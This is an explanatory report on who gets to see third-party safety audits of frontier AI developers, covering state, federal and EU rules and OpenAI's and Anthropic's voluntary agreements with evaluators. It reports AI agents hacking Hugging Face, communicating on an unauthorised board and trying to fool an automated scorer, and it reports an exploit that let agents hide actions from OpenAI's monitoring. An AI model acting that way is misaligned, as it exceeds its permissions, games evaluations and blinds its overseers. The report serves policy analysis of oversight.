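# Disclosure of Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Developers and Its Effect on Competition

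## What an audit of a frontier AI developer produces and who may see it

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies test their own models and publish their own accounts of how safe they are. Outside bodies increasingly check those accounts, using systems and documents that the public never sees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in late September 2026 executives of six companies, including these three, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The decision about who may read the results affects competition as well as safety, because the possible readers include customers choosing between developers and the developers competing for them.

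### How an audit differs from other checks

Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines an auditor as an outside party that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

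Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. A developer that claims very little would pass easily, so the auditor also assesses the company against a statute, industry practice or its own written safety policy. The audit covers the company as well as its models. The flagship product could be well guarded while a less restricted version runs inside the company with wider permissions. Or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could run without any of the safeguards) might sit on a badly protected server. Auditors will rarely find such problems from documents alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a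 million documents help them no more than none.

A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to measure what it can do or to catch it misbehaving. NPR uses the term more loosely, to include assessments of a company's safety protocols. The result describes a model under test conditions. An auditor may use that result or rerun the test, and then checks whether the developer followed its own release rule once it had the score.

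An internal audit department may examine the same records with some independence from the product teams, but its staff work for the company they examine. A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, is even less like a third-party audit. The developer writes it, and although it often mentions outside evaluations, it may give little detail about how the testers reached their results.

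Evaluators told NPR that no standard determines what their reports include or leave out. The closest is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily. It includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. Brundage, some of whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". His definition of an audit therefore describes a target, and most outside reviews to date have covered one model or one safeguard over days or weeks. In its looser sense, "audit" also covers these reviews if the outsider used non-public information to examine the developer's safety claims, systems or practices.

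### What goes into the report

An audit produces findings, which are the auditor's conclusions, and the evidence behind them. Much of the argument over disclosure depends on this distinction, which a pilot review at OpenAI illustrates. METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they discovered an exploit that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The existence of the exploit is a finding, and the steps for using it are evidence.

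In a full report, the auditor also lists the risks and systems it examined and those it left out, with the reason for each omission, such as lack of time or refusal of access. It states a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the work supports. It then gives its conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind each, and the evidence, ideally documented well enough that a second auditor with the same access could repeat the main steps. The report usually ends with recommended fixes.

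Readers tend to skip an audit's scope, but they need it to judge the conclusions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to examine the company's Astra model over five business days before release, although under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced its assessment and ended up with only four days, according to NPR, which cites the group's own disclosure. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have thought the assessment was more thorough than it was.

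The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale proposed in January 2026, are meant to label this difference. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and takes much of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 audit lasts months and covers internal documents and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, though probably not determined fraud. AAL-3 is a standing engagement over several years with authority to look anywhere, so a finding of no serious problems is stronger evidence than the same finding at AAL-1. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company is actively deceiving its auditors, but the scale's proponents thought it infeasible when they published. They want AAL-1 to be the minimum for frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach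 AAL-2 soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit.

### What different readers could do with it

The readers of an audit could include users (often businesses deciding whether to build on a model), rival developers, attackers who want to misuse or steal the model, and regulators.

Users learn from the scope what the audit's favorable findings do not cover. A hospital buying an agent that edits patient records, for example, gets little assurance from an audit of a chat product. A regulator can see what has not been examined and ask why the developer refused access to something. A rival is interested in anything it did not know existed, such as an unreleased model or an internal research tool. An attacker also learns which areas were not examined, but this helps only slightly.

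The level of assurance is the least sensitive part of what an audit produces. A user needs it to know how far to rely on the rest, and a regulator needs it to judge whether to ask for a deeper audit. A rival with a higher level could advertise that, but an attacker would probably have little use for the information.

Commercial effects begin when the audit's conclusions are disclosed. A bad conclusion may lead a user to change supplier or a regulator to open an investigation. A rival can quote it in a sales pitch. The rival can also infer that the audited developer's safeguards are weaker than everyone assumed, and that it could spend less on its own. An attacker learns that a weakness exists, which narrows the search but doesn't show exactly where the weakness is.

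It is harder to decide who should see an audit's reasoning and evidence. With them, a regulator can check whether a conclusion follows, and outside researchers can do the same on behalf of users, few of whom would read test logs. But a rival might also learn how the developer trains and monitors its models, and an attacker might find a working method. Often the same passage would be useful to all of them. Brundage calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and describes one partial way around it. BenchRisk, a tool by his colleague Sean McGregor, assesses the quality of benchmarks (standardised tests for models). An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and vouch for their quality without releasing the company's data.

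Who benefits most from an auditor's recommendations depends on whether the developer has acted on them. Before the repairs, the recommendations amount to a list of unfixed vulnerabilities and interest attackers most. Afterward, the main beneficiary may be a rival developer, which can make the same repairs without doing the research, and this improves public safety. Users can ask for proof that the repairs were made, and regulators can require it, but the proof may come later than the developer's claim. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published.

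### The five choices in a disclosure regime

A disclosure regime is the rules or contract terms that determine who receives which findings, when, and who may redact them. Designing one requires five choices.

The developer almost always receives the audit's findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns assessors who work temporarily inside a developer, assumes that relevant staff, either the whole company or a few designated people, see the full private findings before publication. The findings may also go to the board, a public authority, a closed group of other developers, customers, or the public. The audience can vary within one programme. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which analyses the internals of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's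 work is OpenAI's own researchers, with publication as well.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes levels of disclosure ranging from nothing about a review to detailed or continuing public reports. The levels in between are the fact and dates of the engagement, a verdict, a summary with reasons, and a full report without the most dangerous evidence. At the lowest levels, outsiders cannot judge the scope, quality or conclusions of the work, and the developer faces no public pressure to act on it.

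An auditor that publishes before a flaw is fixed gives attackers a head start, but if it waits too long, the system it examined may have changed substantially. METR and Redwood published on 22 October, ten weeks after they finished. Their findings covered a monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding while they worked.

**Who controls redaction.** Redaction is the removal of a passage before a report goes to its next reader. Few people object when a developer corrects errors of fact or asks an auditor to leave out instructions for an attack. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* draws the line between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment. A developer that crosses that line has editorial control, the power to approve or change what the auditor publishes. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors,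 has agreed to terms that draw a similar line. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, was wary of a comparable promise from Anthropic. She told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Readers may also not find out that something is missing. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

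A statute or a contract can make disclosure compulsory. A contract can also limit disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an exit clause under which the developer may block publication of the findings but must still let the public know the purpose and dates of the engagement. Where no law applies, the parties negotiate the terms, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

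The usual name for a disclosure regime indicates the first choice but leaves the others largely open. The table's columns after the first therefore show settings that are compatible with each name but not required by it.

| Regime | Recipients | Detail | Timing | Redaction | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Findings, with some evidence held back | After the developer has read them, perhaps after repairs | By the auditor, or by the developer within limits | Statute, contract or neither |
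| Confidential disclosure | The developer, or a closed group it has agreed to | Up to the full report | As soon as the auditor has results | The developer decides what goes further | Contract at most |
| Regulator disclosure | A public authority that must keep the findings secret | Up to the full report, with evidence | On a deadline or on request | Little or none | Usually statute |
| Tiered disclosure | Several readers, each with a different version | Full for some, a summary for the public | The fullest version first | Heavier in each wider version | May differ by version |

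The OpenAI pilot was tiered, by agreement and not by law. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report and the public a broad summary.

### Where the positions part

People who favour different disclosure regimes often want much the same thing from audits but disagree about whether a developer would publish a bad finding if nothing forced it to. Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that it would. The safest firm publishes to stand out, the next safest publishes so that customers don't group it with the less safe firms, and so on until customers treat silence as bad news. If this holds for AI, mandatory disclosure adds little. The competing prediction is selective disclosure, in which developers publish favourable findings and withhold unfavourable ones. This can happen because outsiders may not know that an audit took place, and so have no reason to treat silence as bad news.

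Supporters and opponents of publication also disagree about whether it treats developers equally. Suppose two developers run about the same risk with their models and safeguards. One gives an auditor four months of access and publishes a dozen faults, while the other gives four days and publishes none. The more open company looks more dangerous. Opponents can cite this as a reason to keep findings private. Supporters can reply that the problem is uneven audits, and that common rules on access, standards and redaction would fix it. Keeping findings private does not guarantee fairness either, since a regulator that reads everything in private could be more lenient with one company than another without outsiders being able to tell.

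Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for what a firm loses when a disclosure gives competitors useful information. AI companies already worry about a version of this. The Straits Times reports that they fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. What a competitor gains from a published finding is much less clear. A company that reads about a failure in a rival's monitoring might repair its own, relax, use the news to win customers, or do nothing. Rivals who learn from published findings make the whole industry safer if the lessons are mostly about safety. But if the findings also reveal how to build a more capable model, developers have a reason to show their auditors less.

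## What laws and pending bills require to be disclosed

Illinois is the only US state that makes frontier AI developers hire an outside auditor and publish the report. California and New York regulate the same companies without requiring an audit, and the European Union has developers send detailed reports to a regulator. The Illinois requirement begins in 2028, so for now the statute's text is the best guide to how it will work.

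### Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a smaller company with an equally capable model. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

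The auditor checks compliance with the Act's main section, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company assesses and controls catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. A developer that sets lenient thresholds and keeps to them should therefore get a clean report, so a customer comparing two clean reports would learn little about which company is safer.

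The report must also cover the auditor's methods, staff, conflicts of interest and "the nature of the information reviewed". The Act does not require the report to list information the auditor requested but did not receive. A reader could therefore miss a shortfall like the one in SecureBio's review of Astra unless the auditor chose to mention it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post on its website a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The statute's text supports this reading, which also appears in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

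The Act is less clear about whether the officials can then demand the full text, but the more natural reading is that a developer can refuse. The officials may request access to the report, but the Act describes this as access "with redactions", subject to the same redaction rules as the published copy. Read literally, the clause only lets them request what they already have. The state could argue that they must be entitled to a fuller version, because otherwise the clause would be pointless. Another part of the Act gives this argument a little support. It exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the audit report in the officials' possession, along with any of the auditor's working papers that reach them. But an exemption for documents that officials happen to hold doesn't give them a right to obtain those documents. If a developer can refuse, the officials would need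 its consent or a power from outside the Act, such as discovery in a lawsuit.

The developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The list does not include embarrassment or "confidential business information", a looser phrase that appears among the reasons for restricting the auditor's own access, for example by making it read documents on site or forbidding notes. On paper, then, a developer cannot redact a finding merely because it would help a rival's sales. The developer must also describe the character of a redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the underlying concern allows. Readers of the OpenAI pilot were not guaranteed such an explanation.

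However, the developer makes these redactions itself, and the Act assigns nobody to review them. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish a "compliant document", but would have to suspect an improper redaction without seeing the redacted text. The auditor would know if a redaction was improper, but the developer may bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the Act's whistleblower protections are for employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents, which does not obviously include an outside firm. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first-violation maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers.

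A misleading summary would be easier to punish. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about the company's compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer claimed a clean result despite serious deviations, it would be publishing the evidence against itself on the same website, unless the deviations were redacted.

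The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. The wording doesn't tie this period to the model the auditor examined. A company that always has some frontier model on the market may have to keep every report indefinitely, which would help investigators who needed an old audit after an accident.

Illinois does give officials some information that the public doesn't see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the agency a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2029 the agency will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Since the legislature was willing to trust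 officials with sensitive material about unreleased systems, fear of leaks alone can't explain why it let developers redact the officials' copy of the audit.

### California and New York

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and publish a redacted report. It would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request. Illinois adopted similar requirements two years later but did not give its attorney general that right.

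The law that California did pass, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require audits. A large developer, defined by the same $500 million threshold, must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to publish the evaluators' reports or disclose that they disagreed with its conclusions, although a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk would be illegal.

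California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, submitted periodically, and confidential reports of critical safety incidents, normally due within 15 days. State law exempts both from public-records requests. Developers can redact published documents on the same grounds as in Illinois, and must likewise describe and justify each redaction. If a developer commissions an audit voluntarily, the state receives only the findings that appear in one of these documents.

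New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a framework and a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours, and identify themselves and their owners in a statement filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act does not require an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all of them. That is fair for frameworks and incident reports, but the national standard for audits is whatever Illinois requires, because the other two states add no audit requirements.

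California passed two more laws in September 2026, and both regulate auditors more than audits. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A designated organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the report must cover only the organisation's standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and updates to its application, so it can be complete without naming any developer or describing any fault. GovBuddy's summary also mentions a new state commission and reports on the adequacy of safety measures, but neither is in the enacted text.

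The law also doesn't require developers to have an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive to be audited may come from the possibility of lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might commission an audit to show to a future jury, and would then prefer to control who else reads the report.

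AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry will list each auditor's name, contact details, accreditations, registration number and the California laws under which it works, along with a description of up to 500 words. It will also include the auditor's standard operating procedure, from which the auditor may redact trade secrets. Customers will be able to check that an auditor exists and which standards it uses, but the registry won't show whom it has audited or what it concluded.

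The auditor must give the audit report itself to the audited company, but not to anyone else. This report would contain the most candid account of the audit's limits because, unlike the Illinois report, it must describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must also supply the documentation behind its results, and keep the report and documentation for at least ten years. From 2029, these rules will apply to any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, which would seem to include a voluntary audit of compliance with SB 53.

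An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted text contains neither that ban nor a duty to publish, so the contract between auditor and developer determines what the auditor can disclose. The state might obtain a report only if someone alleges that an auditor broke the rules, because the agency can then obtain whatever information is reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor did. That investigation would concern the auditor's conduct, and the law gives the agency no power to routinely collect findings about developers.

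### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. A developer that doesn't sign it must show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting them.

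The code's safety and security chapter comes closest to tiered disclosure. A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework. By the time it releases a model, it also provides a Model Report, which sets out the model's risks, test results and safeguards, and the case for releasing it. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets summaries of both documents, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

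Signatories disclose outside findings to the AI Office through the Model Report. With some exceptions, they must have independent external evaluators test their models in addition to testing them internally. They then attach or link to any available reports from those evaluators and from outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer that signed a restrictive contract with an evaluator could therefore have a reason to withhold the evaluator's report, even though it must send its own report to the AI Office in full. These outside reports cover model evaluations and security reviews, not full audits.

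Publication is also conditional, because a signatory has to publish the summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the signatory makes the initial judgement about whether it is necessary. But a developer that left a bad result out of its public summary would know that a regulator could compare it with the full version, which an Illinois official cannot do. The AI Office can also request further documents and run its own evaluation, with or without independent experts, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. European officials therefore see more than their American counterparts, while the public may see less than readers in Illinois will from 2028.

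### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create two kinds of outside review with different disclosure rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day and had seen no further action as of September.

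The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to have an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework. A developer would count as large if, over 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, send the redacted report to federal officials and to any state attorney general who opted in, and keep the full version for the same period.

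The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and developers would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any published document they redacted. This rule seems inconsistent with two other clauses, under which the Under Secretary receives the redacted audit report and may request access to a redacted one. If the general rule prevails, the Under Secretary would see everything and could check the redactions, while the US attorney general, who would enforce the law, would have only the redacted text. The drafters should clarify which rule applies, because much of the bill's value as an audit law depends on it.

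The bill also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that Illinois lacks. Safety audits are largely about such mechanisms. A developer could use the phrase to remove instructions for defeating a safeguard, which few would object to, or stretch it to withhold a finding that the safeguard didn't work. The bill also drops the word "necessary", although the Under Secretary could write standards for how developers justify redactions.

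The rule against false statements is also narrower. It applies only to the reports that developers publish with new models, and only to statements they know to be inaccurate or misleading. It would not cover a misleading summary of an audit, though other laws on deception might.

The second kind of review would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. These companies would have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. The organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could not withhold a bad report or negotiate its wording after delivery. Each report would have to describe any material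 limits on the organisation's access and any deficiencies it found.

The licensing rules would give these organisations a reason not to soften their findings to please a client. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make.

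It is less clear how much of these reports the public would see. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions publication of the annual compliance audit but not of the verification organisation's assessments. But the bill provides for redactions to documents under the verification section, so its drafters expected some version to be shared beyond the Under Secretary.

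The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. In its summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. If Congress passed the bill as written, the federal publication rule could replace the Illinois one before or soon after the first Illinois audits. Even without preemption, Illinois law lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead, if that law's audit requirements are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. The conditions don't mention publication, so a federal law that keeps audits confidential might qualify.

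### The White House Accord

The Accord on Super Intelligence, as the White House calls it, has no legal force. Six companies signed it at the White House in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

None of those commitments requires a company to publish audit findings. A company could hire an auditor, have a committee of directors read the report and keep the findings internal. The commitments also don't specify what may be redacted or how soon anyone else must be told of a serious fault. The signatories have to settle these terms in their own contracts, as OpenAI and others have begun to do.

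### The rules compared

The table compares each set of rules on the five choices. For laws that require no audit, it shows what a developer or auditor must disclose instead.

| Rules | Recipients | Detail | Timing | Redaction | Compulsion and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The public; the state agency and attorney general get the same redacted report | Summary of findings and redacted audit report | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | By the developer, on listed grounds, with reasons | Statute; annual audits from 2028 |
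| California SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for confidential reports | Framework, risk summaries and the extent of outside involvement | By each model's release; about every three months for internal use | By the developer, on the same grounds as in Illinois | Statute, in force since January 2026; no audit required |
| California SB 813 | The state agency and legislature | The verification organisation's methods, funding and governance | Yearly, starting at least 12 months after designation | By the verification organisation, with reasons | Statute; criteria due by 2028; no audit required |
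| California AB 1405 | The developer for the audit report; the public for the auditor's details | Full report to the developer; no findings in the registry | Registry by 2029; no date for publishing findings | The auditor may withhold trade secrets in its procedures | Statute; sets rules for audits without requiring one |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The public; a state office for incident reports and ownership details | Framework and a report on each new model | By each model's release; 72 hours for incidents | By the developer | Statute, from January 2027; no audit required |
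| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public where necessary | Full Model Report to the AI Office, with available outside reports; summary for the public | By each model's release | Almost none for the AI Office; by the developer for the public | Binding Act, voluntary code |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The public and officials; apparently an unredacted copy for the Under Secretary | Summary of findings and redacted audit report | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | By the developer, including to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Bill, in committee as of September 2026 |
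| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | The Under Secretary and the developer | Full report on whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months, to both at once | None provided for in the report to the Under Secretary | Same bill; largest developers only |
| White House Accord | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | Left to each company | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |

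## What auditors may publish under voluntary agreements

No US law will require an audit of a frontier AI developer before 2028, so for now an American auditor's right to publish depends on its contract with the company it examines. In 2025 OpenAI did much of the reporting itself. It told the Future of Life Institute that METR and Apollo Research were among the outside groups that had tested its o3 model, and that it reported on their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). In 2026 outside researchers began working inside OpenAI for days or weeks at a time, and a public dispute began over control of their reports.

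### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee investigate what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

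The researchers agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on its premises that evening, expecting to stay two days. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They noted in their second report that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI might have supplied the missing data anyway, but this suggests that auditors who can write about gaps in their evidence are more likely to get them filled.

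The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans for repairs. Because the researchers had agreed not to investigate these subjects, there were no findings on them for OpenAI to redact. A business deciding whether to use OpenAI's agents would probably want to know about all three.

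Within the agreed scope, the researchers could describe the general terms of their engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, which is most of what people working inside a company learn. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. Where they couldn't, the report would open with a statement on whether anything important was missing. According to the published statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text identifies. This is useful to readers, but it covers only the conclusions the researchers were allowed to reach.

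The largest redaction identified in the report is of quotations from the agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of it in their private report to OpenAI. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantitative detail about the transcripts and part of one agent's name. Losing the quotations is more serious, because the researchers relied on the agents' reasoning to explain the agents' motives, and readers can't check a paraphrase against the original.

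OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Few people would object to a developer correcting facts, but changes of emphasis are harder to judge because they can affect which findings a reader remembers without removing any. Without the earlier draft, outsiders can't tell whether these changes softened the report.

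METR depends on good relations with developers, and its researchers worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They acknowledged that this concern, which did not arise from any contract, affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

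A clause guaranteeing editorial independence wouldn't remove this pressure, because an auditor that hopes to be invited back would still have a reason to be gentle. The Illinois law will reduce the problem by making developers hire an auditor every year, but they will still choose which one.

During the same weeks that summer, METR and Redwood accepted weaker publication rights for their other OpenAI review, which covered the company's monitoring system. They couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, although some earlier evaluations had allowed this. Channel NewsAsia reported that they expected more transparency in future.

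### The September promises

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed a similar principle, called "editorial independence". According to Reuters, OpenAI also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, but developers could protect sensitive information.

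A contract could be consistent with the wording of both promises and still leave readers with little information. For example, an auditor might conclude that a monitoring system fails under certain conditions, and the developer might then remove the test results and the description of those conditions. The auditor would still control its finding, but outsiders would have to take it on trust.

In a public letter that month, evaluators set out their minimum conditions, which were independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The demand for protection addresses the concern that a developer can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report by choosing a different evaluator next time. METR had described a similar concern in August.

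Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had meanwhile promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted it. Outside groups had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests would miss much of the risk, because a model can cause harm while the developer is still using it internally, as happened with Hugging Face, and because the risk also depends on the developer's own procedures and monitoring.

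To judge the risk of an unreleased model, an auditor may need its training data, monitoring records and internal test results. Rivals would most like to see the same material, which makes it harder to agree on what the auditor may publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the overlap between important trade secrets and evidence of risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

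### The October dispute and Anthropic's terms

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking far more control than their public statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. To keep proprietary information from rivals, the companies also discussed having their employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

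These sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The review of its monitoring system, published two weeks later, didn't follow that practice, although work on the review had begun in July, before OpenAI made that statement.

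Anthropic said the claim that it was seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

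Anthropic's terms for new firms contradict Amodei's promise, because the power to approve a report is editorial control. Anthropic is reasonably concerned that new firms will misunderstand what they see, but it could deal with most misunderstandings by commenting on a draft and publishing a reply. The power of approval also lets it block accurate reports. A new firm would find this hard to resist because it has no reputation with other developers to rely on.

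This makes the terms for Anthropic's first embedded evaluator particularly important. In September the company chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that Faculty's evaluators would have employee-like access. It also noted that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other companies, and that the press releases announcing the evaluation didn't address this potential conflict of interest.

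Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. Reuters' October report does not place Faculty in either of Anthropic's two groups or give specific terms for its redactions or staff interviews. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could approve Faculty's reports before publication. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

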